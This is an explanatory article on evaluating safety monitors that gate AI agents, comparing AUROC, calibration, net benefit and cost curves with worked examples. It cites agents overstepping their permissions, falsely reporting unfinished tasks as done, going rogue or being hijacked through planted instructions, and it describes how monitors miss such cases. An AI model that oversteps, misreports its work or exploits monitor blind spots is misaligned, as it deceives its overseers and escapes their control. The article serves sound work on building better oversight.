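# Why offline scores for safety monitors mislead once the monitor controls an agent

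## Safety signals, gates and the scores used to rate them

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, works through a task over many steps by using tools to run commands, edit files, search the web or move a robot arm, for example. Agents often fail and occasionally do damage, so developers run monitors alongside them. A monitor produces a safety signal, which is a number computed while the agent works and meant to rise with the risk of failure or harm. The monitor can be a classifier, a probe, a second model or a simple rule. A gate is a rule that changes what the agent does when the signal crosses a threshold. It may block the next action, undo the last one or hand the task to a person.

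Researchers usually rate a monitor before anyone connects it to a gate. They take finished runs and label each one good or bad. A run is an agent's whole attempt at one task, which papers also call a trajectory, rollout or episode. The researchers then compute how well the monitor's signal separates good runs from bad ones, or how closely its probabilities match what happened. The result is an offline score, which measures the monitor on recorded runs that it did not influence.

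### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs through. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of calls. The main product may be edited files on the user's machine rather than the message.

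*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) expresses the same loop in symbols. The agent is a policy $\pi$ that maps the history so far to an action, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. The environment executes $a_t$ and returns an observation $o_t$, which joins the history for the next step. A live monitor must score a run from its prefix alone, meaning the part that has happened by the time the score is due. If a gate changes one action, it can change every later observation, and therefore every later input to both the agent and the monitor.

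Monitors can check the actions an agent proposes or the tool outputs it receives. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor for each, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A classifier checks risky proposed actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so a persuasive excuse from the agent cannot influence its decision. A separate probe scans tool outputs for planted instructions before they reach the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from August 14.

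### Where the signal comes from

The easiest signal to obtain is the agent's stated confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the model print a number from 0 to 100 next to every action, estimating the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Subtracting that probability from one gives a safety signal.

A monitor needs a little more access to use token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, and computes a probability for each candidate before it picks one. A monitor can average the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, or measure how spread out the distribution was (its entropy). It can also sample several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they disagree. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, accept any of these signals once it has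 been converted into a probability of eventual success at each prefix.

Other monitors use a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an output. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. For robots, *SAFE* (2025) trains a network of one or two layers on features from a robot model's final layer, and it only needs labels for whether each whole run failed. Out-of-distribution detectors typically treat successful runs as normal and measure how far the current run is from them. *SAFE* points out that a general-purpose robot constantly meets unfamiliar tasks and doesn't necessarily fail at them.

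A critic is a second model that reads the transcript and estimates whether the run is going wrong. Most of this work on agents is recent. Almost none of the 120 papers in the core collection of *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) are from before 2024.

### What a gate can do with it

Blocking is the mildest gate that stops an action. When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives a tool result with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path, and the run continues. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A warning is weaker than a block, and the probe on tool outputs only adds a note to the agent's context that the content looks suspect.

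Rolling back means undoing the last action, restoring the environment and letting the agent try again. This is easy in a simulator but impossible after the agent has sent an email. A gate can also stop the run to save money, or restart it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that uses 15 to 20% fewer tokens by restarting unpromising runs, but raises false alarms on 5% of good runs. The usual last resort is to ask a human, which for a robot can mean a person taking over the controls.

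A "bad case" is a single dangerous action for Claude Code's classifier, but for most failure predictors it is a whole run that ends without solving the task. The scores below apply to both.

### True positives, false positives and the ROC curve

Setting a threshold turns the signal into a yes-or-no alarm with two rates: the true positive rate, which is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of good cases it flags. Claude Code's classifier has two stages, a fast filter and a slower second look at whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full pipeline flagged 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, so the true positive rate fell from about 93% to 83%.

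Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are bad before any gate acts, because each is calculated within only one group. The base rate varies a lot. In one public collection of 80,036 coding runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, 83% failed, compared with 52% in another collection of 67,074 runs with a different model.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under the curve is called the AUROC. It is 0.5 on average for a signal that carries no information, and 1 for a signal that ranks every bad case above every good one.

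Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists what that area means: it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. So you can compute it without drawing anything, by comparing every bad case with every good case. With $n_B$ bad cases and $n_G$ good ones,

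$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_B \, n_G}.$$

Take seven invented runs, three of which failed. The last column holds the same signal cubed.

| Run | Outcome | Signal | Signal cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| B | succeeded | 0.7 | 0.343 |
| C | failed | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| D | failed | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| E | succeeded | 0.4 | 0.064 |
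| F | succeeded | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| G | succeeded | 0.1 | 0.001 |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. Run A outranks all four successes, for 4 points. Run C outranks E, F and G but not B, for 3 points. Run D ranks below B, ties with E and outranks F and G, for 2.5 points. The AUROC is 9.5/12, or about 0.79. The area under the curve is the same when straight lines join its corners, which lie at false positive rates of 0, ¼, ¼ and ½ with true positive rates of ⅓, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Hanley and McNeil counted pairs this way for one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. The ratings earned 2,642 points over 2,958 pairs, an AUROC of 0.893.

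Repeating the count with the cubed column gives the same AUROC of 0.79, because cubing never changes which of two numbers is larger. The same holds for any rescaling that preserves order. However, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 stops runs A, B and C when it uses the original signal, but only run A when it uses the cubed one.

### How the signals compare offline

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that published AUROCs for agent failure predictors often fall between 0.85 and 0.94, but scores vary widely by type of signal. *SAFE* compared many signals on a robot model called OpenVLA, using tasks the detectors had not been trained on. The best signal from token probabilities reached 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Disagreement among ten sampled actions reached 0.65, distance from earlier runs 0.69, and the better of two probes 0.73.

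A bigger model is not necessarily a better monitor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report a task as done when it is not, using 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83, while no language model used as a judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt.

A signal's score also changes when the agent changes. Hathidara started with a small model whose stated confidence was close to useless, with AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 in three test environments. Training against the eventual outcomes of recorded runs raised these to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Token entropy had been the better signal before training, but afterwards its AUROC dropped to 0.40 and 0.43 in two of the environments, worse than guessing, because the agent had become most certain of its wording on the steps that led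 to failure.

### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of a monitor's scores, but their size can matter too. An operator would like a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of failure. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. For a monitor that predicts failure, about 80 of 100 runs scored at 0.8 should fail.

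Real signals take many different values, so the usual check groups the runs into bins. Within each bin $B_m$ you compare the average stated probability with the share of runs that actually failed. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed}(B_m) - \text{stated}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

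Here is an invented example with 100 runs:

| Stated probability of failure | Runs | Average stated | Share that failed | Gap | Gap × share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.09. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, prefers ECE to the plain sum of the gaps because the weights keep a nearly empty bin from dominating the result. But the weights can also hide a large error in a bin with few cases. The top bin in the table, where a gate would be most likely to act, is off by 30 points and adds no more to the total than the bottom bin, which is off by 6. The same introduction suggests also reporting the largest gap in any bin for applications where large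 errors are unacceptable.

The ECE of the stated confidence of Hathidara's agent, measured with ten equal-width bins, fell from 0.42 before training on live runs to less than 0.12 afterward.

### Offline and closed-loop evaluation

People like these scores partly because anyone can download tens of thousands of labelled runs for free and test a new monitor on them without running an agent. Recordings also help with rare events. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in an actual session and someone to catch and label it. Computing an AUROC or an ECE also doesn't require choosing a threshold or stating how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. Swets (1988), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, recommended ROC analysis for similar reasons. It is unaffected by the choice of threshold or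 by how common the bad cases are, and it puts very different systems on one scale.

Offline scores work because the recorded run ended the way it did regardless of the monitor. In a closed loop, however, the monitor's output changes the agent's actions, and so the later inputs to both. An alarm at step five leads to a different sixth step, different observations and later scores, and perhaps a different ending. Closed-loop evaluation therefore runs the agent with and without the gate and compares the outcomes.

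Medicine has long distinguished a test's accuracy from its practical value. *Receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) plots* (1993), written for clinical chemists, makes this distinction for laboratory tests. A better offline score does not always mean better outcomes once the signal is used to intervene. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points when its alarms triggered interventions.

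## When a higher AUROC means a better gate

Suppose a developer has two monitors, tests both on recorded runs and connects the one with the higher AUROC to a gate. That choice is sound if five premises hold:

1. The monitor with the higher AUROC also has the higher ROC curve at every false positive rate the gate might run at, so the two curves do not cross there.
2. The pairs of cases that the AUROC compares are pairs the gate has to tell apart.
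3. The signal arrives while there is still time to act on it.
4. An alarm changes the outcome in a known way.
5. The cases the gate meets in use resemble the cases in the test.

We assume for now that premises 2 to 5 hold in their simplest form. The gate scores every action before it runs, blocking a harmful action prevents all of its harm, and blocking a harmless one causes a fixed delay. Deciding what to block is then an ordinary classification problem, but the monitor with the higher AUROC can still make the worse gate.

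### What a gate costs

A gate can miss a harmful action, at a cost $C_M$, or block a harmless one, at a cost $C_F$. If a share $p$ of actions is harmful (the base rate), the average cost per action is

$$\text{cost} = p\,(1-\text{TPR})\,C_M + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}\,C_F,$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates at the chosen threshold. Without a gate every harmful action goes through, and the cost is $p\,C_M$. The gate is cheaper than that only if

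$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} > \frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}.$$

The left side is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely an alarm is on a harmful action than on a harmless one. The right side depends on the job, not on the monitor. The condition is equivalent to having fewer than $C_M/C_F$ false alarms per true alarm. An operator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block can accept up to 100 false blocks for each harmful action stopped.

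The right side also determines how far to lower the threshold. Each step down catches more harmful actions and blocks more harmless ones. Whatever the area under the curve, a step is worth taking as long as the ROC curve is steeper than $(1-p)C_F/(p\,C_M)$. If the curve starts out shallower than that and only gets flatter, it is best to have no gate.

### Curves that do not cross

AUROC always picks the right monitor when monitor X's ROC curve is at least as high as monitor Y's at every false positive rate. Whatever threshold Y uses, X can run at the same false positive rate with at least as high a true positive rate, so it produces no more false alarms and no more misses. (On a straight stretch of the curve between two thresholds, a gate can reach the points in between by choosing randomly between the two.) X is therefore at least as good for every operator, whatever the base rate and however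 they weigh false alarms against misses. The area under X's curve is also at least as large. Hand and Anagnostopoulos, who are among AUROC's main critics, accept this as the intuitive case for it in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012).

Real curves tend to cross, however. Hand (2009) explains in *Measuring classifier performance* that developers usually improve a classifier in small steps and compare each version with the last. Similar classifiers have similar curves, so one is unlikely to be higher everywhere. Hand cites an earlier comparison of many classifiers on ten public datasets. Only one dataset had a classifier that beat the rest across the whole curve.

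### A better AUROC and a useless gate

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a miss counts as a loss of 100 and a false block as a loss of 1. Monitor A's ROC curve is two straight segments, from the origin to a false positive rate of 0.01 and a true positive rate of 0.70, then to the top right corner. Monitor B's curve has the same form, but its segments meet at a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.95. The AUROC is about 0.845 for A and 0.925 for B.

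Per 1,000 actions, the average loss without a gate is 100. A gate at A's corner misses 0.3 harmful actions on average, for a loss of 30, and blocks about 10 harmless ones, for a loss of 10, so its total loss is 40. A gate at B's corner misses only 0.05 harmful actions, for a loss of 5, but blocks about 100 harmless ones. Its total loss is 105, so the operator would do better to switch it off.

Moving B's threshold doesn't help. An alarm is worth raising only if its likelihood ratio, which is the slope of the ROC curve, is at least 999/100, or 9.99. B's curve has a slope of 9.5 up to its corner and is nearly flat after that, so any alarms B added would do more harm than good. A's curve starts with a slope of 70, well above the required ratio.

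The two curves cross at a false positive rate of about 7.6%. B is higher across the remaining 92% of the horizontal axis, which is why it has the larger area, but a gate for rare harms has to run on the other side of the crossing. With other costs the answer changes:

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | No gate | A at its corner | B at its corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 102 |
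| 100 | 100 | 40 | 105 |
| 200 | 200 | 70 | 110 |
| 360 | 360 | 118 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 310 | 150 |

Gating with A is better than having no gate when a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false block. For B, the threshold is about 105 times, and B becomes better than A at about 360 times. A higher base rate of harmful actions has the same effect as giving misses more weight. On a test set where half the actions are harmful, B would therefore look far better than A, even if a miss were correctly weighted at 100 times a false block. The formula should use the deployment's base rate, which can be very different from the benchmark's.

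Claude Code's two-stage classifier involves the same choice. Its fast filter alone has a likelihood ratio of about 11. The full pipeline's is about 200, but it misses more real oversteps. If one action in 1,000 were an overstep, the second stage would be worth having unless a miss did more harm than roughly 780 false blocks. The 780 figure is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases.

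*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a case in which a monitor that reads an agent's activations became a better gate while its AUROC fell. Its training objective was changed to the area under the ROC curve at false positive rates up to 10%. The full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the working threshold the true positive rate rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and the false positive rate fell from 0.087 to 0.067. This result was exploratory and came from test data that had already been examined. A variant aimed at a 5% false positive rate failed badly, with the true positive rate dropping from 0.719 to 0.574. The result shows that choosing by AUROC can reject the better gate, but not that training on part of the curve reliably produces one.

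### Rare harms

When there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, B blocks about 105 harmless actions for each harmful one it stops, while A blocks about 14. B's false positive rate of 10% would be tolerable if harmful actions were common.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect on detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) would be 0.004, or about 250 false alerts per true one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.936 raised about three false alerts per true one at the 2% rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%. In the main comparison, only a word-frequency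 detector with an AUROC of 0.999 kept its precision above one half at the 2% rate. The kind of harmless cases in the mix mattered as much as the rarity of attacks.

*StepShield* (2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for two monitors, tested on data where 8.1% of runs had gone rogue. A language model used as a judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the good ones, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A rule-based monitor caught 86% of the rogue runs but flagged 78% of the good ones. Only 8.9% of its alerts were correct, hardly better than the 8.1% you would get by flagging runs at random. *StepShield* presents 8.1% as a realistic base rate, but if one run in 1,000 went rogue, the judge's rates would produce about 59 false alarms for every correct alert.

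A gate can still be worth using when a large share of its alarms are false, though. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors fall on safe runs. At worst that is about 1.4 false alarms per true one, so a gate with this record would be worth using whenever a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Most operators would easily accept that, but the number of false alarms per true one rises in proportion as harm gets rarer.

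When bad cases are rare, many researchers replace AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that this area is not generally the better measure in such cases, and they warn that it can favour improvements for groups in which bad cases are more frequent. The area also doesn't account for how much harm a miss or a false alarm causes.

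### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians have a measure that includes the costs. They ask at what probability $t$ of disease a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. At that probability, the expected cost of not treating, $t\,C_M$, equals the expected cost of treating needlessly, $(1-t)\,C_F$, so $C_F/C_M = t/(1-t)$. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $t = 0.1$, which means accepting nine false positives for each true one. In the example with A and B, $t$ is 1/101, or about 1%.

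Net benefit is the share of cases in which the monitor correctly raises an alarm, minus the false alarms converted at this exchange rate:

$$\text{NB}(t) = p\,\text{TPR} - \frac{t}{1-t}\,(1-p)\,\text{FPR}.$$

For A at its corner, this comes to 0.60 per 1,000 actions, so the gate is worth as much as one that stops 0.60 harmful actions and never blocks a harmless one. For B it is −0.05. Multiplying these values by the cost of a miss gives the amounts in the table, where A saves 60 and B loses 5.

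A decision curve plots net benefit against $t$, alongside lines for never intervening and always intervening. A monitor is worth using only at values of $t$ where its curve lies above both lines. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, point out that neither AUROC nor calibration is enough to determine whether a model beats these two policies at a given threshold. They build scoring rules that maximise net benefit over a set of thresholds. They also prove that a larger area under the net benefit curve raises the lower bound on a related ROC measure over the same thresholds. The reverse doesn't hold, since B has a high AUROC but a negative net benefit.

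### Cost curves

Computer scientists developed a similar plot, the cost curve. Its horizontal axis is the false alarm's share of the two costs, $c = C_F/(C_F + C_M)$, which is the same number as $t$. If you scale the costs so that they add up to 1, the average cost of a gate is

$$R(c) = c\,(1-p)\,\text{FPR} + (1-c)\,p\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) calls this regret, because it is zero for a perfect monitor. For each fixed threshold, regret is a straight line in $c$. The cost curve is the lowest of these lines at each $c$. If one monitor's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its cost curve is never higher than the other's.

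Two papers from 2025 connected the medical and the computer science versions. Substituting the definitions gives

$$\text{NB}(c) = p - \frac{R(c)}{1-c}.$$

Flores and colleagues prove the relation in this form, and Millard and colleagues prove it with a loss twice as large. At any single value of $c$, the monitor with the highest net benefit therefore also has the lowest regret, so an operator can choose a monitor by either measure.

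Averaging net benefit over several values of $c$ can lead to a different conclusion than averaging regret, because the two use different units. Net benefit holds the penalty for a miss constant and lets the penalty for a false alarm vary. Regret holds the sum of the two penalties constant. Net benefit suits agents when the possible harm is the same everywhere but some gates interrupt a person and others only make the agent try again. If the harm also varies between deployments, neither unit is necessarily right. Millard and colleagues work through several medical treatments and conclude that one has to derive the weights from the situation.

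### AUROC as an average over unknown costs

All of this assumes that someone can specify the costs, but often nobody can. For example, a deleted file is a nuisance to some of a monitor vendor's customers and a disaster to others. AUROC can be calculated without specifying costs, which Hand counts among its merits.

AUROC can be read as an average over possible costs, and Hand worked out which average it is. For each $c$, the best threshold is the score at which the probability of harm equals $c$. An evaluator who doesn't know $c$ can choose a distribution over its possible values and average the lowest achievable regret. Now choose that distribution indirectly, by drawing the threshold from the monitor's own scores. Let $f_B$ and $f_G$ be the densities of the scores of bad and good cases, and $f = p f_B + (1-p) f_G$ the density of all scores. The value of $c$ that makes a score $s$ the best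 threshold is $p f_B(s)/f(s)$. Putting this into the regret and averaging over $f$ gives

$$p(1-p)\int \bigl[f_B(s)\,\text{FPR}(s) + f_G(s)\,(1-\text{TPR}(s))\bigr]\,ds = 2p(1-p)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

Each of the two terms integrates to the probability that a good case outranks a bad one, which is 1 − AUROC. So ranking monitors by AUROC gives the same order as ranking them by this average. But the distribution over how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm comes from the monitor's scores, so it differs between monitors. Hand calls AUROC incoherent for this reason, because the relative severity of the two errors depends on the job and can't depend on which monitor is tested.

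Each straight stretch of an ROC curve corresponds to one ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false block. The operator's ratio was 100. At a base rate of one in 1,000, A's AUROC puts 99% of its weight on a ratio of about 3,300 and 1% on a ratio of 14. B's puts 90% on about 18,000 and 10% on 105.

Hand also shows a reversal on a small set of bank customers. A classifier using the customers' age, family and phone ownership had an AUROC of 0.567, and one using their housing costs and debts had 0.591. With the same error weights for both, the first scored higher, 0.038 to 0.035 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both classifiers are close to useless and the gap is tiny, so the example proves only that the classifiers' ranking can change.

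### The replies to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, answered that the incoherence comes from assuming that people choose the best threshold. They drop that assumption. Draw $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and independently set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen case. The expected loss, on a scale twice that of regret, is then

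$$2p(1-p)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{2}.$$

The expected loss decreases steadily as AUROC rises, and the distributions are the same for every monitor. People do often choose thresholds badly, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. But the formula describes an operator who sets the threshold without considering how bad each kind of error is. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.501 for the worst possible ranking and 0.499 for a perfect one, because nearly all the loss comes from choosing thresholds at random. In a second version, which weights bad and good cases equally, AUROC matters more, but a perfect monitor still has a loss of 0.25. AUROC ranks monitors consistently for someone who won't choose a threshold, but anyone who builds a gate has to choose one.

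Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) extended this into a general scheme where each common score is the expected loss under some method of choosing thresholds. They recommend using the method that fits what you know about the deployment. An earlier version, *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), also links AUROC to an operator who decides what share of cases to flag, when every share is equally likely.

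Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) argue, without appealing to costs, that AUROC is incoherent when the gate judges each case by its own score alone. They make an exception for screening with a limited budget, such as when a fraud team can investigate only a certain share of transactions. The threshold then depends on how the other cases scored, and it can reasonably differ between classifiers. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC for this setting when the budget is unknown. With a fixed number of alarms, every extra true alarm replaces a false one, so the ranking of monitors doesn't depend on the costs.

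A team that reads the most suspicious agent transcripts every evening is in this position, but a gate isn't, because it must allow or block each action before later ones are scored. Even for the evening team, AUROC gives as much weight to results from reading 90% of all transcripts as to results from reading 1%, an assumption that Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider almost never appropriate. If the team could check the top 1.1% of actions in the earlier example, it would find about 70% of the harmful ones with A and about 10% with B.

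### Fixing the weights in advance

Hand's own remedy is the H-measure. It averages the lowest achievable regret over $c$ as before, but uses the same distribution of $c$ for every monitor, and rescales the result so that a useless monitor scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Evaluators who have a view about how bad each error is should use a distribution that reflects it. For everyone else, Hand proposed a default, the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks where the two errors are equally bad.

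That default suits rare harms poorly because it puts only about 0.1% of its weight on cases where a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers wrote to Hand and Anagnostopoulos about problems in which bad cases made up 2.4% or 0.032% of the data, and in 2012 the two proposed a new default, Beta($1+p$, $2-p$), which peaks at $c = p$. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the peak lies where missing a fraud is about 1,000 times as bad as questioning an honest payment. But the distribution is broad, so it still puts only about 4% of its weight on ratios of 50 or more. Flach and colleagues had already objected that the H-measure is a variant of the area under the cost curve, and that its hump-shaped weighting is no less arbitrary than giving every $c$ equal weight.

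Weighting all values of $c$ equally leads to a much older measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none). Suppose a gate raises an alarm whenever the stated probability $s$ is at least $c$. On a harmful action, it errs for every $c$ above $s$, with regret $1-c$, which adds up to $(1-s)^2/2$. On a harmless action, it errs for every $c$ up to $s$, with regret $c$, which adds up to $s^2/2$. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret over all values of $c$. (Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two when they state the theorem, but it appears in their appendix.) Because this gate compares the monitor's probabilities directly with $c$, the Brier score, unlike AUROC, also gets worse when those probabilities are wrong.

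But the full range from 0 to 1 includes many costs that nobody would consider. Critics in medicine made this objection to the Brier score in 2017, and Flores and colleagues repeated their simulation with a million cases, 20% of them positive. These are four of the simulated tests:

| Simulated test | AUROC | Brier score, full range | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score, 5% to 20% only |
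|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Well calibrated | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Severely underestimating risk | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The first two tests have the same AUROC, but at a threshold of 5% one has a net benefit of 0.17 and the other 0.10. The highly sensitive test has the worst full Brier score of the four (lower is better), although it has the highest net benefit at 5%. It has the best Brier score when the score is restricted to thresholds between 5% and 20%.

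The restricted score is simple to compute. Choose the lowest and highest plausible values of $c$, call them $a$ and $b$, and replace every probability outside that range with the nearest end of it. The average regret over the range is then

$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\Bigl[\text{mean}\,(y-\hat{s})^2 - \text{mean}\,(y-\hat{y})^2\Bigr],$$

where $y$ is the outcome and the hats mark values limited to the range. Doctors disagree, for example, about whether to offer a drug that prevents breast cancer at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model with a threshold of 2% in mind. Its AUROC was 0.591, against 0.606 for the best alternative, and its full Brier score was much worse, at 0.0415 against 0.0263. Between 1.66% and 3% it had the lowest regret of all the models they compared. *The VOROS* (2024) proposes another measure for ranges, which adds the costs to the ROC plot as a third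 dimension and takes a volume instead of an area. It also allows for an uncertain base rate.

So an operator who doesn't know exactly how bad a miss is relative to a false block can still do better than AUROC by setting a lower and an upper limit on that ratio. In the example with A and B, suppose the operator believes that one miss is as bad as somewhere between 50 and 200 false blocks. A is the better gate over that whole range, so the operator doesn't need an average. The choice of weights for the average matters only if the range extends past 360.

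## What calibration adds and what it leaves out

After deciding how bad each kind of error is, an operator still has to choose a threshold. If the monitor only ranks actions, this takes labelled data. The operator tries different thresholds on that data and keeps the one whose errors would have been least bad in total. If the monitor instead outputs a correct probability of harm, the operator can calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is, without labelled data.

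### The probability threshold

Let $q$ be the probability that an action is harmful, $c$ the cost of a needless block (the cost itself now, not its share of the total) and $b$ the net gain from a justified block. On average, blocking gains $q\,b - (1-q)\,c$, which is positive exactly when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+b}.$$

The gate's blocking threshold is the probability of harm at which blocking and allowing have equal expected value, like the probability at which the doctor in the discussion of net benefit was indifferent. If a justified block gains as much as a needless one loses, the threshold is 50%. If it gains four times as much, the threshold is 20%. The gain must be net of any loss the block itself causes. For example, if every block causes a delay worth 1, a justified block that prevents a loss of 100 gains 99, and the threshold is exactly 1%.

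Flores and colleagues prove that this threshold minimises regret for any calibrated monitor, as long as the base rate is the same in testing and in use. One monitor can therefore serve customers with very different costs.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) show in *Know What You Don't Know* how much harm bad probabilities can do. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a language model's solution to a maths problem. People often read these scores as the probability that the solution will end correctly. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes $\log(0.01)/\log(1-p)$ attempts, which is 2 for $p = 0.9$ and 44 for $p = 0.1$.

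With the raw scores, this rule nearly always allotted one attempt, and a small Llama model solved 23% of 500 problems. With recalibrated scores, it allotted about 41 attempts on average, and the model solved 46%, close to the 48% it reached with a fixed 64 attempts. Every setup used the raw scores to select the best attempt, so the ranking was the same throughout. But some of the improvement came from the recalibrated rule's deliberately conservative, low estimate of $p$.

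A calibration error adds to a gate's loss only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold, as Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) show in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. The added loss is then $(c+b)$ times the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. The invented table of 100 runs with an ECE of 0.09 illustrates this if every run has its bin's average score and $c = b = 1$, which puts the threshold at 0.5. In the top bin, the monitor's score is 0.90 and 60% of runs fail. Both numbers are above 0.5, so this 30-point error adds no loss. In the next bin, the score is 0.60 and 45% of runs fail, so the gate intervenes when it shouldn't and the added loss is 0.10 per run.

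Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this with six hate-speech classifiers on 14 datasets. ECE barely correlated with how much recalibration improved decisions, while an estimate based on their formula accounted for 88% of the variation in that improvement. They also prove that an operator can move the threshold instead of recalibrating the scores, provided that the observed frequency never falls as the score rises.

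### Reliability and resolution

Calibration by itself guarantees very little. A monitor that gives every action the same probability of harm, equal to the base rate, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. A gate that uses this monitor must either block every action or allow every action.

The Brier score separates the two qualities involved. Let $f$ be the forecast, $r(f)$ the share of bad cases among those with forecast $f$, and $p$ the base rate. Then

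$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,(f - r(f))^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,(r(f) - p)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + p(1-p).$$

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the outcome rates in the groups the monitor distinguishes differ from the base rate, so higher is better. The last term depends only on the task.

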